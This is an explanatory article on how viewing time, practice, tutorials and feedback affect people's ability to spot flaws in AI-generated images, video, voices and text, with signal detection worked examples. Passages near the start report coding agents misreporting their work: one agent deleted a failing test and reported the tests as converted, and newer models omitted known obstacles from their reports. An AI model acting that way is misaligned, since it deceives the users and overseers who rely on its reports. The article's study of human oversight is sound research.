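# How viewing time, repetition, training and feedback affect people's ability to find flaws in AI output

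## What counts as a flaw and how detection is measured

In human evaluation of AI output, people judge the text, images, code and reports that AI systems produce. Developers use it to compare models, to train them and to look for failures before a release. Other people do it informally when they decide whether to believe a chatbot's answer. The judge usually has little time and few samples, and so can miss flaws that only show up after a long look or across many outputs.

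Developers also use such judgments to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. If raters miss a flaw in the time they have, the training does not discourage it and may reward it.

Most of the relevant experiments use output from one of three types of model. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks trained against each other, one to make images and the other to distinguish them from real ones. Many older studies of fake faces used GANs. A diffusion model, such as Midjourney, Stable Diffusion or Adobe's Firefly, starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce an image, usually following a written prompt. A language model is trained on a large amount of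 text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it writes by doing this repeatedly. Chatbots are language models with further training, and so are coding agents, which also run commands and edit files.

### Flaws in one output, across many, and against the facts

In a Firefly image of someone wearing a denim jacket and a red backpack, the backpack's strap merges into the jacket. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) classifies such flaws as "functional implausibilities", meaning objects that couldn't work as built. A judge can find this flaw from the picture alone, but whether they notice it depends on where they look and for how long. Defects like this one are often away from the main subject.

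In Franz Kafka's *Give It Up*, a man who has lost his way asks a policeman for directions and is told to give it up. *Echoes in AI* (2025) reports on 100 continuations that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote from the first part of the story. In 50 of them the policeman tells the man to take the second left, in 18 he tells him to take the second right, and 16 mention a bakery as a landmark. A reader who sees only one continuation can't find this flaw, however long they study it, because the flaw is that the same details recur across continuations.

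The repetition extends beyond one old model and one short story. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports that 88.3% of 20,000 stories from four current models contain at least one of 11 words, which include character names, places and professions. The training data doesn't seem to be the cause, since only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used in the later training of OLMo 3, an open model, contain any of those words. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) collected similarity judgments from people and automatic methods for ten models, and found that the models' stories were consistently more alike than human ones. The strongest models converge on a generic narrative that comes close to an individual human story but lacks the variety of many human authors, so a reader who sees only one story can miss the sameness.

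A systematic flaw is one that recurs across a model's outputs because of how the model works. Such a flaw is hard to detect in a small sample, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose each continuation of the Kafka story is an independent draw.

- A reader of one continuation has no chance of meeting a repeat.
- A reader of five has an 81% chance of meeting the second left at least twice, but only an 18% chance of meeting the bakery twice.
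- A reader of twenty has about an 85% chance of meeting the bakery twice.

And meeting a repeat is only the opportunity to notice it.

Judges can't find some flaws however long they look or however many outputs they read. Suppose an agent can't open a file it needs, works around the gap, and writes a confident summary that doesn't mention the file. The summary reads well, and only someone who knows about the file can see what's missing. A current example comes from the two models announced in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). According to the highlights of their safety report relayed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

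*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a real case in which a user asked a coding agent to update a set of software tests. One test kept failing, so the agent deleted it, then reported the tests as converted, with a green tick. The agent's working record showed the deletion, but the part of its summary that covered the tests did not. Zhang found severe overselling of this kind in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public dataset and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Zhang's own research group, Transluce. Overselling counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences. A language model scored the sessions from their full transcripts, which is more than most users will read.

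The boundaries between these cases depend on the judge as well as the output. Kamali and colleagues include a Firefly picture of Ukrainian servicemen in white shirts and hats that aren't commonly part of the uniform. Someone who knows the uniform can see the flaw in the picture, but anyone else would have to look it up. While generating over 3,000 images with three different tools, the researchers also noticed that Firefly's people tend to be unnaturally cheerful, a pattern they probably wouldn't have recognized from a single image of a person smiling.

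### Spotting AI and spotting errors

Most controlled studies test whether people can tell AI output from real or human-made content (source detection), not whether they can find flaws in it. Supervisors of AI systems usually need error detection, which means deciding whether an output is wrong or defective when its source is already known.

Researchers probably prefer the source question (whether an image is real or AI-generated) because they generated the fake images and collected the real ones, so they already know the right answers. To study error detection, someone first has to establish which outputs are wrong, and for a long legal memo or a large code change that can take more work than the experiment itself.

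How well people identify AI output is an unreliable measure of how well they find flaws in it. A person can correctly identify an AI image without finding any defect, just from a glossy look that they associate with AI. It's also possible to find a defect and still get the source wrong. Kamali and colleagues cite a 2021 study of deepfake videos by Wöhler and colleagues in which participants noticed the artifacts but rarely linked them to manipulation. Scoring these participants only on source detection would understate their ability to notice flaws.

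Text shows the difference between error detection and source detection even more clearly. People tend to treat grammatical errors as a sign of AI writing, which Kamali and colleagues, citing Jakesch and colleagues, list among the flawed rules of thumb. A reader who spots every grammatical error is doing well at one kind of error detection, but is doing badly at source detection if those errors lead them to conclude that a machine wrote the text.

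Finding flaws also requires different knowledge from detecting whether AI made something. Someone who has learned the habits of image generators, such as how they render hands and lettering, has learned something about AI, but they would need to know about medicine to catch a wrong dose in a medical answer. Source detection doesn't apply to the agent with the missing file, since everyone involved already knows that an AI wrote the summary.

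The source experiments are still of some use. If people need several seconds to find a merged strap when they're looking for fakes, they probably need several seconds when they're checking a picture for mistakes. But this is an assumption, and it becomes less reliable the more a flaw depends on what the judge knows rather than what is visible.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

A judge who flags 90% of AI-made images may also flag 90% of real ones, in which case they can't tell the two apart. Researchers therefore need two numbers to measure detection. The hit rate is the share of flawed (or AI-made) items that the judge flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound (or real) items that the judge flags by mistake.

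Signal detection theory turns the pair into two more informative quantities, sensitivity and the criterion. It assumes that every item gives the judge some amount of evidence of fakeness. AI items usually give more than real ones, but the amount varies within each group, so the two groups form overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the amount of evidence the judge needs before saying "fake".

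The formula for sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A judge who can't tell the two kinds of item apart has equal hit and false alarm rates, and a d′ of zero. The usual measure of the criterion, c, is minus one half of the sum of the same two z values. It's zero for a judge with no lean either way, and negative for one who is quick to say "fake".

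Here is a worked example. Participants in the experiment by Kamali and colleagues were right about 76% of AI images and 74% of real photographs, on a set from which the researchers had dropped the easiest items. The hit rate is 76%. The false alarm rate is what's left over from the real photographs, 26%. Then z(76%) is 0.71 and z(26%) is −0.64, so d′ is about 1.35. The criterion comes out at −0.03, which is almost no bias. (These are pooled rates from thousands of people, so 1.35 doesn't describe any one of them. Pooling people with different thresholds usually drags d′ down a bit.)

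Suppose this average participant reads an alarming article about deepfakes, becomes more suspicious, and now needs less evidence to call something fake. Their ability to tell real from fake hasn't changed, but their hit rate rises to 90% and their false alarm rate to 47%.

| | Before | After the article |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 76% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 26% | 47% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.35 | 1.36 |
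| Criterion (c) | −0.03 | −0.60 |
| Accuracy if half the items are AI-made | 75% | 72% |
| Accuracy if nine in ten are AI-made | 76% | 86% |
| Accuracy if one in ten is AI-made | 74% | 57% |

The bottom three rows are the case against accuracy as a measure. The article did nothing for this person's ability to tell real from fake, and yet their accuracy falls slightly, rises by ten points or collapses, depending entirely on the mix of items that the experimenter chose. A study that reports only the share of fakes caught would call the article a successful training programme. (The sums assume that the judge behaves the same way whatever the mix, which people often don't when flaws are rare.)

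Real data can be ambiguous in this way. Participants in the same image experiment began by calling 63% of images fake, and the lean shrank after only a few images. The 63% may reflect the mix of images rather than suspicion, since 450 of the 599 images in the pool were AI-made and the researchers didn't try to show an even mix for the first few months. A judge with a 76% hit rate and a 26% false alarm rate would call about 64% of the pool fake with almost no bias. The shrinking lean is better evidence of a moving criterion, because the mix had no obvious reason to change between a participant's first image and their tenth.

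Small samples also make d′ imprecise. If one judge sees ten AI images and ten real ones and scores close to these rates, the 95% interval around a d′ of 1.35 runs from roughly 0.2 to 2.5, or from nearly guessing to excellent. With a thousand of each, the interval narrows to about 1.2 to 1.5.

### One item or two

The examples so far use single-item tasks, in which the judge gives one verdict on one image. The judge has to decide how suspicious to be, so the answers reflect both sensitivity and criterion, and the researcher needs the false alarm rate to separate them.

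In a two-choice task, the judge sees one AI item and one real item and picks the AI one. A tendency to call items fake can't help, because the judge knows that exactly one of the pair is fake. The score is therefore close to a pure measure of sensitivity, apart from any habit of favouring the left or the right. The task is also easier than judging single items. Under the standard model, a person with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.35 gets 75% right on single items (given no bias and an even mix) and 83% right on pairs. So if people score 75% on single items in one study and 83% on pairs in another, the second group isn't necessarily any better at detection.

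Outside the laboratory, people almost never compare a flawed output with a sound one knowing that one of them is flawed. Raters in RLHF often compare two answers, but they are choosing the better one, and both may be flawed. If both have the same flaw, the choice between them carries no information about it, which is a problem for training when flaws are systematic.

### Changing one thing at a time

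Viewing time, practice, training and feedback tend to occur together in real life. A person who uses a model daily sees more outputs, looks longer at some of them, reads tips online and sometimes finds out that they misjudged one. Experiments try to separate the effects of these factors.

To test the effect of viewing time, the experimenter controls how long participants can see each image. Kamali and colleagues let participants judge five images without a time limit, then randomly assigned each later image a limit of 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or no limit. Random assignment matters because people who choose their own viewing time look longer at images that puzzle them, so a simple comparison could make longer viewing seem useless or even harmful.

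The effect of the number of items is harder to measure because people quit. On the same website, 75% of participants saw 16 images or fewer, while one gave 502 responses. People who continue past 100 images are probably keener than average and may have been better from the start. The researchers therefore compared people only on their first ten images, using the 15,205 participants who had seen at least ten. Repetition can also mean either seeing many different items, which might teach a judge the patterns in a model's output, or seeing the same item again, which mostly offers another chance to catch something.

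A clean way to test instruction is to give a guide to a random half of the participants and have everyone judge the same items. False alarms are especially important in these studies because a list of telltale signs may simply make people suspicious, as the article did in the example above.

Feedback means telling people after each judgment whether it was right. People who get feedback on 50 items also get practice on them, so an experiment needs a second group that judges the same items without feedback to separate the two effects. Even with this comparison, feedback can raise scores without helping people see anything new in the images. It gradually reveals how common the fakes are, and people who work that out can adjust how readily they call an image fake.

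## Experiments that vary how long people look

The best evidence on viewing time comes from a public website that Kamali and colleagues ran in 2024. In the main phase, 37,568 visitors judged 599 images as "real" or "AI-generated", giving 539,749 answers in total. After the fifth image, the site set a random time limit for each image, told the visitor the limit in advance, and started the clock when they clicked to reveal the image. After each answer, it showed them whether they were right. Because the site chose a new limit at random for each image, the same people contributed to every condition, and whatever they learned from the feedback affected all the conditions about equally.

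| Time on screen | AI images judged correctly | Real photographs judged correctly | AI images judged no better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 72% | 43% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 77% | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | little change | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | little change | 17% |
| No limit | 82% | little change | 17% |

Four more seconds raised accuracy by five percentage points on both kinds of image. After that, accuracy kept rising only on the AI images. People missed 28% of AI images at 1 second and 18% at 20 seconds, a drop of more than a third. In Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* (2025), Matthew Groh, who led the research, calls a few more seconds of looking "a simple intervention that anyone can use".

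With longer viewing, people caught more fakes without misjudging more real photographs. Sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.17 at one second to 1.48 at five. If accuracy on real photographs stays at 77%, d′ reaches about 1.65 at 20 seconds and the criterion hardly changes.

The plateau on real photographs makes sense because they rarely contain anything that proves they're real. A fake can contain a decisive flaw, such as a hand with six fingers, which viewers are more likely to find if they look longer. But viewers who have found no flaw in a real photograph after five seconds probably won't become much more confident that it's real by continuing to look.

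Kamali and colleagues describe the images in the last column both as ones that people identified "below random chance" and as ones that people misclassified at rates consistent with guessing. The second description fits the results better. The first is hard to reconcile with the averages. If 43% of the AI images had scored below 50% at one second, the other 57% would have to average at least 89% to bring the mean up to 72%, and the researchers had already dropped every image that people got right more than 90% of the time. Each image got a little over a hundred answers per time limit on average, so even an image that 58% of people got right would be statistically consistent with guessing. On that reading, 43% is the share of fakes on which people reached no clear verdict after a one-second look, not the share that fooled most people.

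### What the extra seconds find

Kamali and colleagues sort the flaws in AI images into five types:

- Anatomical implausibilities are errors in bodies, such as extra fingers or an overlong neck.
- Stylistic artifacts are qualities of the whole picture, such as waxy skin or a cinematic gloss.
- Functional implausibilities include the merged backpack strap, a guitar with slack strings, and garbled lettering on a shirt.
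- Violations of physics include shadows that point in different directions and reflections that don't match.
- Sociocultural implausibilities are scenes that are unlikely or out of place, such as bathing suits at a funeral.

Four of the researchers labelled the flaws in the 218 images that people got right less than 80% of the time, and colleagues checked the labels. They found violations of physics in only 20 of these images and sociocultural implausibilities in 12, so the analysis of viewing time covers only the other three types of flaw.

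After looking for one second, people correctly judged 55% of images with functional flaws, 59% of those with anatomical flaws and 60% of those with stylistic flaws. With no time limit, accuracy improved by 18% for functional flaws and by 11% for each of the other two types. The paper doesn't specify whether these are percentage points. If they are, accuracy on functional flaws rose from 55% to 73%, making them the easiest of the three types. If the gains are relative, it rose to about 65%, roughly level with the others. Either way, accuracy on functional flaws had reached only 60% after five seconds, so about half of the gain or more came later.

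The likely reason is that these flaws are usually outside the main subject, and the viewer has to know how the object should look. One image shows a woman with a tennis racket. Her face and hands look fine, but the racket is asymmetrical, its strings aren't taut, and the pattern on her shirt has glitches. Only 54% of answers about this image were right. To find the flaws, a viewer has to move on from the face to the racket and remember what a racket looks like.

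Visitors' comments also suggest that people look at bodies first. The site invited people who thought an image was AI-generated to explain why, and a language model sorted the 34,675 comments by theme. Anatomy came up in 61% of the comments and functional problems in 21%, although functional flaws were the most common type in the labelled images (59% had them, while 51% had anatomical flaws). The comparison is rough because the comments also covered the easy images, where a mangled hand may have been the obvious thing to mention.

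Many images also contain more than one of the three types of flaw, so people may have spotted an image that counts as "functional" by a flaw in the hands. The researchers randomised the viewing time but couldn't randomise which flaws an image had, so images with functional flaws may differ in other ways that make a longer look useful, such as having more objects.

These results may not fully carry over to other people and other images. The visitors came to the site to test themselves and knew that fakes were likely, and those who stayed longest supplied most of the timed answers. None of this biases the comparison between time limits, because each image's limit was random. But someone scrolling through a news feed isn't looking for flaws such as a merged strap, so seeing an image for twenty seconds may not help them find one.

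The choice of images probably makes viewing time look more useful than it would be for a random sample of AI output. The researchers kept only AI images that they didn't recognise as AI-generated at first glance, and hand-picking also made the images harder in general. They then excluded from the analysis the 68 AI images and 4 real ones that people got right more than 90% of the time. Most of the excluded images were presumably obvious within a second, so extra time could hardly have helped with them, and the remaining images are largely ones where a second look might matter.

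The images are also old. They were made with Midjourney versions 5 and 6, Firefly Image 2 and versions of Stable Diffusion that were current in early 2024, and Kamali and colleagues expect newer models to make subtler errors. Careful viewing could become more important if the remaining flaws are mostly functional, but it won't help if models stop making visible errors.

### Displays shorter than a second

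Well before diffusion models became common, researchers briefly showed people generated pictures, mostly to rank models and not to study the viewers. In *Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks*, Denton, Chintala and colleagues (2015) showed 15 volunteers pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, each for a duration picked at random from 11 options between 50 and 2,000 milliseconds, and collected about 10,000 judgments. They assumed that accuracy depends on viewing time and varied the duration to compare the models fairly. The volunteers judged around 40% of the best model's pictures to be real, compared with 10% or less for an ordinary GAN and over 90% for real pictures.

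Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019), in *HYPE*, turned viewing time into the score itself. Their test looks for the shortest display at which a person can still tell a model's images from real ones, using a method from the psychology of perception called an adaptive staircase:

1. A countdown from three prepares the evaluator.
2. An image appears, for 500 milliseconds the first time.
3. Four patches of visual noise follow, for 30 milliseconds each. They wipe out the afterimage, so that the evaluator can't go on inspecting the picture once it has gone.
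4. The evaluator answers "real" or "fake" and learns whether that was right.
5. After a right answer the next image appears for less time, and after a wrong answer for more, within a range of 100 to 1,000 milliseconds.

Each evaluator does three blocks of 150 images, half of them fake. The evaluator's score is the most frequent display time in each block, averaged over the three blocks. A higher score means a better model, because people needed more time to spot its fakes.

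The sizes of the steps determine how accurate people are at the point where the staircase settles. If an evaluator is right with probability p, the display time stops drifting when

p × (step down) = (1 − p) × (step up).

Zhou and colleagues aim for p = 75%, which requires the step up to be three times the step down. Their paper gives the reverse, 10 milliseconds up and 30 down, and *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* (2021) repeats these figures. Those steps would settle at 25%, and even someone who was guessing would quickly reach the 100-millisecond floor. Since the better models scored far above the floor, the two numbers are probably swapped in the text but correct in the software.

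The best model was StyleGAN, a GAN known for photorealistic faces. Evaluators needed 363 milliseconds for its large, detailed faces and 439 for small ones of 64 by 64 pixels, while two weaker GANs scored the shortest time the test allowed. Other evaluators judged the same kinds of images with no time limit, and the extra time had no visible benefit. They were right 72% of the time on the detailed faces, compared with the 75% that the staircase was meant to hold at about a third of a second. On the small faces they were right only 49% of the time and missed 62% of the fakes. Practice may explain part of this, because the staircase group judged 450 images each, with feedback on every one, and the untimed group judged 100.

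Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Detect AI-generated faces in a glance?*, used short displays to ask about the viewers instead. They presented the work at the 2025 meeting of the Vision Sciences Society. Thirty-eight people judged 112 faces at six durations, from 17 to 1,000 milliseconds, and the effect of time depended heavily on how the face was made:

| Kind of face | Judged correctly | Effect of a longer display |
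|---|---|---|
| Real photographs and Stable Diffusion | over 83%, even at 17 milliseconds | little room to improve |
| Face-swaps (one person's face put onto another's) | about 20% | accuracy rose |
| StyleGAN | about 7% | no improvement, and accuracy even fell |

The viewers called 93% of the StyleGAN faces real, so they scored 7%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. They made these judgments with some conviction, and more time made them slightly more convinced. This fits an earlier finding, cited in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), that people judge some AI faces to be human more often than they do actual human faces.

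Signal detection theory shows how extra time can hurt detection. Suppose a longer look adds no new evidence and only makes the viewer's impression of the picture less noisy. The viewer will then judge the picture more consistently by how it typically looks to them, even when that impression is wrong. If a fake's typical impression lies half a standard deviation on the "real" side of the viewer's criterion, the viewer will call it fake 31% of the time. Halving the noise lowers that to 16%. For a fake that lies equally far on the "fake" side, halving the noise raises the figure from 69% to 84%.

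To change their answer from "real" to "fake", viewers have to find something they hadn't seen before. This happened with some of the images on Kamali and colleagues' site. People called one image fake 27% of the time after one second and 70% after twenty, and for two others the rate rose from 38% to 65% and from 44% to 82%. The same may happen faster with face-swaps, because joining two faces can leave a mismatch that viewers recognise once they see it. Time helps when there is a cue to find and the viewer interprets it correctly. StyleGAN faces seem either to lack such a cue or to have one that viewers misread, at least within a second. The eyes can move only a few times in a second, and Zhao and colleagues also found that people looked mostly at the nose, whatever the type of face.

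People can do much better on faces of this family when they have more time. In *Analysis of Human Perception in Distinguishing Real and AI-Generated Faces* (Huang, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2024), 20 people looked at faces on a television screen for as long as they liked and caught 74% of the fakes from StyleGAN-3, a later version. The studies differ in too many other ways to credit the extra time for the jump from 7% to 74%. Huang and colleagues suspect that some of their fakes were of very low quality, and they told participants halfway through how accurate they had been. Zhou and colleagues' evaluators also did far better than 7% in well under a second, after passing an entry test and with constant feedback. Accuracy differs much more between these studies than it does with viewing time within any one study.

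Images can also be deliberately altered to mislead people who see them only briefly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) slightly altered ordinary photographs of, for example, cats until ten image-recognition programs classified them as dogs. They showed the altered photographs to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by visual noise. People made more mistakes on these than on the originals or on a control version with the same alteration flipped upside down, so the alteration did more than blur the picture. In another condition, neither of the two available answers was right. For instance, people might see an aeroplane and have to choose between cat and dog. They leaned towards the answer that the alteration was designed to suggest.

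Elsayed and colleagues conclude that the altered images fool people who have little time to look, but not people with unlimited time. The first claim is well supported. Their evidence for the second is mostly the pictures themselves, which readers can inspect at leisure, and an email survey in which 13 participants looked again at one image, a spider that many had taken for a snake. They didn't vary the display time in the experiment, so the results don't show how long a person would need to look to avoid being fooled.

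### When viewers choose their own time

Most studies let people answer when they're ready and record how long they took. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, did this with an online quiz in which users judged 20 images per session from a pool of 120 pictures of men and women. The fakes were the most convincing results from Midjourney version 7. The 165 users were right 54% of the time and took 7.3 seconds per image on average. Quick answers were close to random, and slower ones were more accurate. Sessions with higher scores also took longer.

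Pavão concludes that people need to inspect an image deliberately, for more than ten seconds, to beat chance by a meaningful margin. He bases this partly on a graph with one curve for the response times of right answers and another for wrong answers, which cross at about 15 seconds. But such curves are normally scaled to have the same area. If these are, the crossing is the point at which accuracy equals the overall average, for the following reason. Let a be the overall accuracy, and f and g the heights of the curves for right and wrong answers at some response time. Accuracy at that time is

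a × f / (a × f + (1 − a) × g),

and when f = g this is simply a, or 54%. Chance is 50%, so people would have passed it at some earlier point. The upward trend is still there, but 15 seconds has no special status.

The bigger problem is that users chose how long to look. Keen users may look longer and also know more about image generators, in which case less keen users wouldn't improve by slowing down. Some users may have spent longer on a picture because they had already spotted something and wanted to make sure. The quiz also saved only completed sessions, so the data leave out people who got bored and quit.

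In other studies that let people choose their viewing time, longer viewing instead went with lower accuracy. Kim and Kim had 1,664 people judge portraits with no time limit. On phones, participants took 3.2 seconds over portraits from ChatGPT-4o and got 80% right, while they took 2.7 seconds over portraits from Google's Imagen 3 and got 88% right. Presumably, the harder portraits made people hesitate.

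Age can also distort such comparisons. In Kim and Kim's phone group, older participants were slower, and their accuracy was about 0.6 percentage points lower for each additional year of age. Pooling their answers with those of younger people would make slower answers look less accurate, even if every individual did better on the pictures they took longer over.

A viewer's suspicion can also determine how long they look. Huang and colleagues tracked people's eyes and found that they inspected faces more when they went on to call them fake. The faces they inspected most thoroughly were real ones that they wrongly called fake. These viewers had enough time, but they had probably become suspicious, looked for a flaw, and mistaken something for one.

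Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake*, found much the same with video. They showed 24 people silent clips of about 13 seconds, which viewers could replay, and asked whether the person in the clip was, for example, Barack Obama. Wrong answers took 11.7 seconds on average and right ones 9.3. Viewers also spent longer on clips that they judged not to show the named person, whether or not they were right to. The times aren't directly comparable with Pavão's because viewers weren't asked whether the clips were real or fake, but difficulty and suspicion would produce this pattern.

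The choice of images also affects accuracy far more than viewing time does. Kim and Kim's participants got 85% right at around three seconds per portrait, while Pavão's participants got 54% right at more than seven seconds. Both studies used fakes from 2025 models, but Pavão picked the most convincing of several attempts at each image, while Kim and Kim generated theirs by a fixed procedure.

### Video, voices and text

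Experiments that randomly assign viewing time seem so far to be confined to still pictures, though they would settle many of these questions for other kinds of output. For video, *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) tracked the eyes of 40 people and held every clip at five seconds, which prevented differences in viewing time from confounding the results but left the effect of viewing time unknown. Viewing time is also harder to define for video, because a clip has its own length and a flaw, such as an object that vanishes behind a tree, may last only a few frames. Stopping the clip early removes evidence, while replaying it gives the viewer a second chance to see the same evidence, and an experiment would have to distinguish these two effects.

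Such an experiment would be useful for video, because people are now bad at judging it. *Synthetic Realities* (2026) reports that viewers identified only 43% of clips generated from a written prompt as AI-made, and wrongly called 36% of real clips AI-made. This gives a d′ of about 0.2, which is close to no ability to tell them apart. Viewers did better with clips animated from a still image, identifying 79% of them. A second viewing might help a lot with prompt-generated clips if their flaws are brief and away from where people tend to look, but it won't help if the clips resemble StyleGAN faces.

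Extra time lets a viewer look around a picture, but it lets a listener only hear more of a recording or hear it again. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) varied attention instead of time by giving some listeners a light extra task, and found no systematic change in accuracy. Time and attention aren't the same, but the result at least suggests that concentrating a little more wouldn't help people who miss a cloned voice.

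In the evidence on text, readers again chose how long to take. An experiment with Czech texts found no effect of response time. A time limit would also affect readers differently from viewers. People can roughly take in a whole photograph in one second, but they can read only a few words in that time, and they can't notice a contradiction between the first paragraph and the last until they have read both.

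## Experiments on practice and feedback

The visitors in Kamali and colleagues' study and the evaluators in Zhou and colleagues' study got both practice and feedback, so either could explain any improvement. Other researchers have compared people who got feedback with people who only practised.

### Seventeen pairs of Czech texts

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) compared judgments made with and without feedback by 254 native speakers of Czech, most of them young and university-educated. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, the first 500 words of a human text and asked it to continue in the same style. Each participant then judged 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words, one from the model's continuation and one from the human text. They said which was easier to read, which a human had written, and how confident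 they were on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants randomly assigned to get feedback saw the correct answer after each pair, with both passages still on the screen. The rest saw their results only at the end.

One pair continues a story about an unhappy conductor. In the human passage, he closes his eyes and sees a woman called Zdeňka blowing him a kiss from the violas. GPT-4o's passage jumps to a mushroom expert called Patrik and has four sentences in a row that begin with "I love".

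People with feedback were right 65.1% of the time, and people without it 55.4%. Each pair contained exactly one AI text, so a greater readiness to say "AI" can't explain the difference of about ten points. Under the standard model, sensitivity (d′) was about 0.19 without feedback and 0.55 with it, which is still low.

The gap opened up during the session. With feedback, the log-odds of a right answer rose by 0.053 per trial. (The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm.) Each trial therefore multiplied the odds by about 1.05. There are 16 steps from the first pair to the seventeenth, and

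e^(16 × 0.053) ≈ 2.3.

For a group that averages 65%, this is a rise from about 55% on the first pair to about 74% on the last. The estimate is imprecise, since the 95% interval for the slope runs from 1.5 to 3.5 times the odds.

Without feedback, the slope was −0.012 per trial, not significantly different from zero. Even the top of its 95% interval would mean a gain of only about four percentage points over the session, so practice alone helped these readers little or not at all. The two groups' slopes differ by nearly four times the standard error of the difference. This comparison is needed because Milička and colleagues fitted a separate model to each group, and finding a significant slope in only one group doesn't prove that the slopes differ.

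People found the AI passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs, but they tended to assume that the easier passage was the human one. Much of what they had to learn was that this assumption was backwards. Anyone who always picked the harder passage as human would have been right about 70% of the time, which is better than the feedback group's average. The odds of a right answer were higher when the human passage seemed easier than when the AI passage did, by a factor of 7.9 without feedback and 3.4 with it, so feedback weakened the assumption but did not eliminate it.

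A few people without feedback were wrong most of the time, but nobody in the feedback group was. Someone who can't tell the passages apart should be right about half the time, so these few had probably noticed a real difference and attached the wrong label to it.

### Faces and erased objects

Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring (2020), in *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios*, ran a similar comparison with faces. Their 496 participants each judged nine real photographs and nine faces generated by StyleGAN, one at a time. The researchers again chose at random which participants would be told after each face whether it was real.

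| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes judged correctly | 60.4% | 70.9% |
| Real photographs judged correctly | 74.8% | 74.9% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.93 | 1.22 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The feedback group was better at telling the faces apart, because hits rose to 71% while false alarms stayed at 25%. If feedback had only made people more suspicious, the same rise in hits would have pushed false alarms to about 35%. The criterion also moved towards neutral, because people without feedback had leaned slightly towards answering "real".

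The study has two weaknesses. Participants could answer "I don't know", which the researchers scored as wrong and the last two rows of the table count as a wrong verdict. Some of the gain on fakes may therefore come from participants becoming more willing to give a verdict. The results also leave out the 95 people who quit early. The feedback group ended up smaller (233 against 263), which could easily be chance, but could also be because hearing "incorrect" led less accurate participants to quit.

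The largest set of data on how people learn over successive images comes from Deep Angel, a website that used AI to erase objects from photographs and fill in the gap, for example by replacing a boat with more sea. In *Human detection of machine manipulated media*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2019) showed visitors an altered photograph beside an untouched one, asked which was altered, and then revealed the answer. Among the 7,576 visitors who made at least ten guesses, accuracy rose from 78% on the first pair to 88% on the tenth and then levelled off. These visitors took an average of 74 seconds to get through the ten pairs.

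The site drew the photographs at random each time, so later pairs weren't easier than earlier ones. But every visitor got feedback, and Groh and colleagues don't determine how much of the gain came from it and how much from simply doing the task. The altered photographs were submitted by users, while the untouched ones came from a standard research dataset. If the two collections differ in style, the feedback may also have taught visitors to recognise that difference, which has little to do with erased objects.

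In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (2022), Nightingale and Farid found much less learning. The 315 people who judged real faces and fakes from StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN, were 48.2% accurate, about what guessing would give. Another 219 people, who first took a short tutorial on common artifacts and then got feedback on each face, were 59.0% accurate.

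*A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces* (Chen, Seo and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy didn't improve over the 128 faces each person judged, despite the feedback. The gain of nearly 11 points must therefore have been there from the start or appeared within the first few faces. The tutorial is more likely than the feedback to be the cause, but the experiment can't confirm this because no group got feedback without the tutorial. A quick rise over the first ten faces, like the one on Deep Angel, would also be hard to see in a session of 128.

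### Playing for credit

Two older experiments used a game called Real or Fake Text. Players see a passage one sentence at a time, starting with a human-written sentence, and try to spot where a language model takes over. They earn five points for an exact guess, one fewer for each sentence they are late, and none for guessing too early. After every round, the website reveals the true boundary.

In the pilot for *RoFT*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2020) paid 200 crowd workers to play ten rounds each and found that they improved little or not at all. The workers earned the same whether they were right or wrong, and about a quarter of them failed an attention check that included instructions on what to answer.

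The larger study, *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023), recruited students from two sections of a university course on AI. Most of the passages came from versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Students in the first section got basic instructions and a fixed amount of course credit for 30 minutes of play, and their scores showed no upward trend (the correlation with the number of rounds played was −0.06). Students in the second section got a detailed guide to spotting generated text, and their credit depended on their score. Their scores rose with practice, with a correlation of 0.42. This correlation shows how consistently scores rose but does not measure the size of the gain.

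Both sections saw the right answer after every round, so feedback isn't enough by itself. The same students got both the guide and the incentive, so the study can't separate their effects. The guide may have told them what to look for, the credit may have made them try harder, or neither may have worked without the other. In an exit survey, the best predictor of a student's score was having read the guide. But students who bother to read the guide probably also pay more attention during the game, so this doesn't show that the guide itself raised scores.

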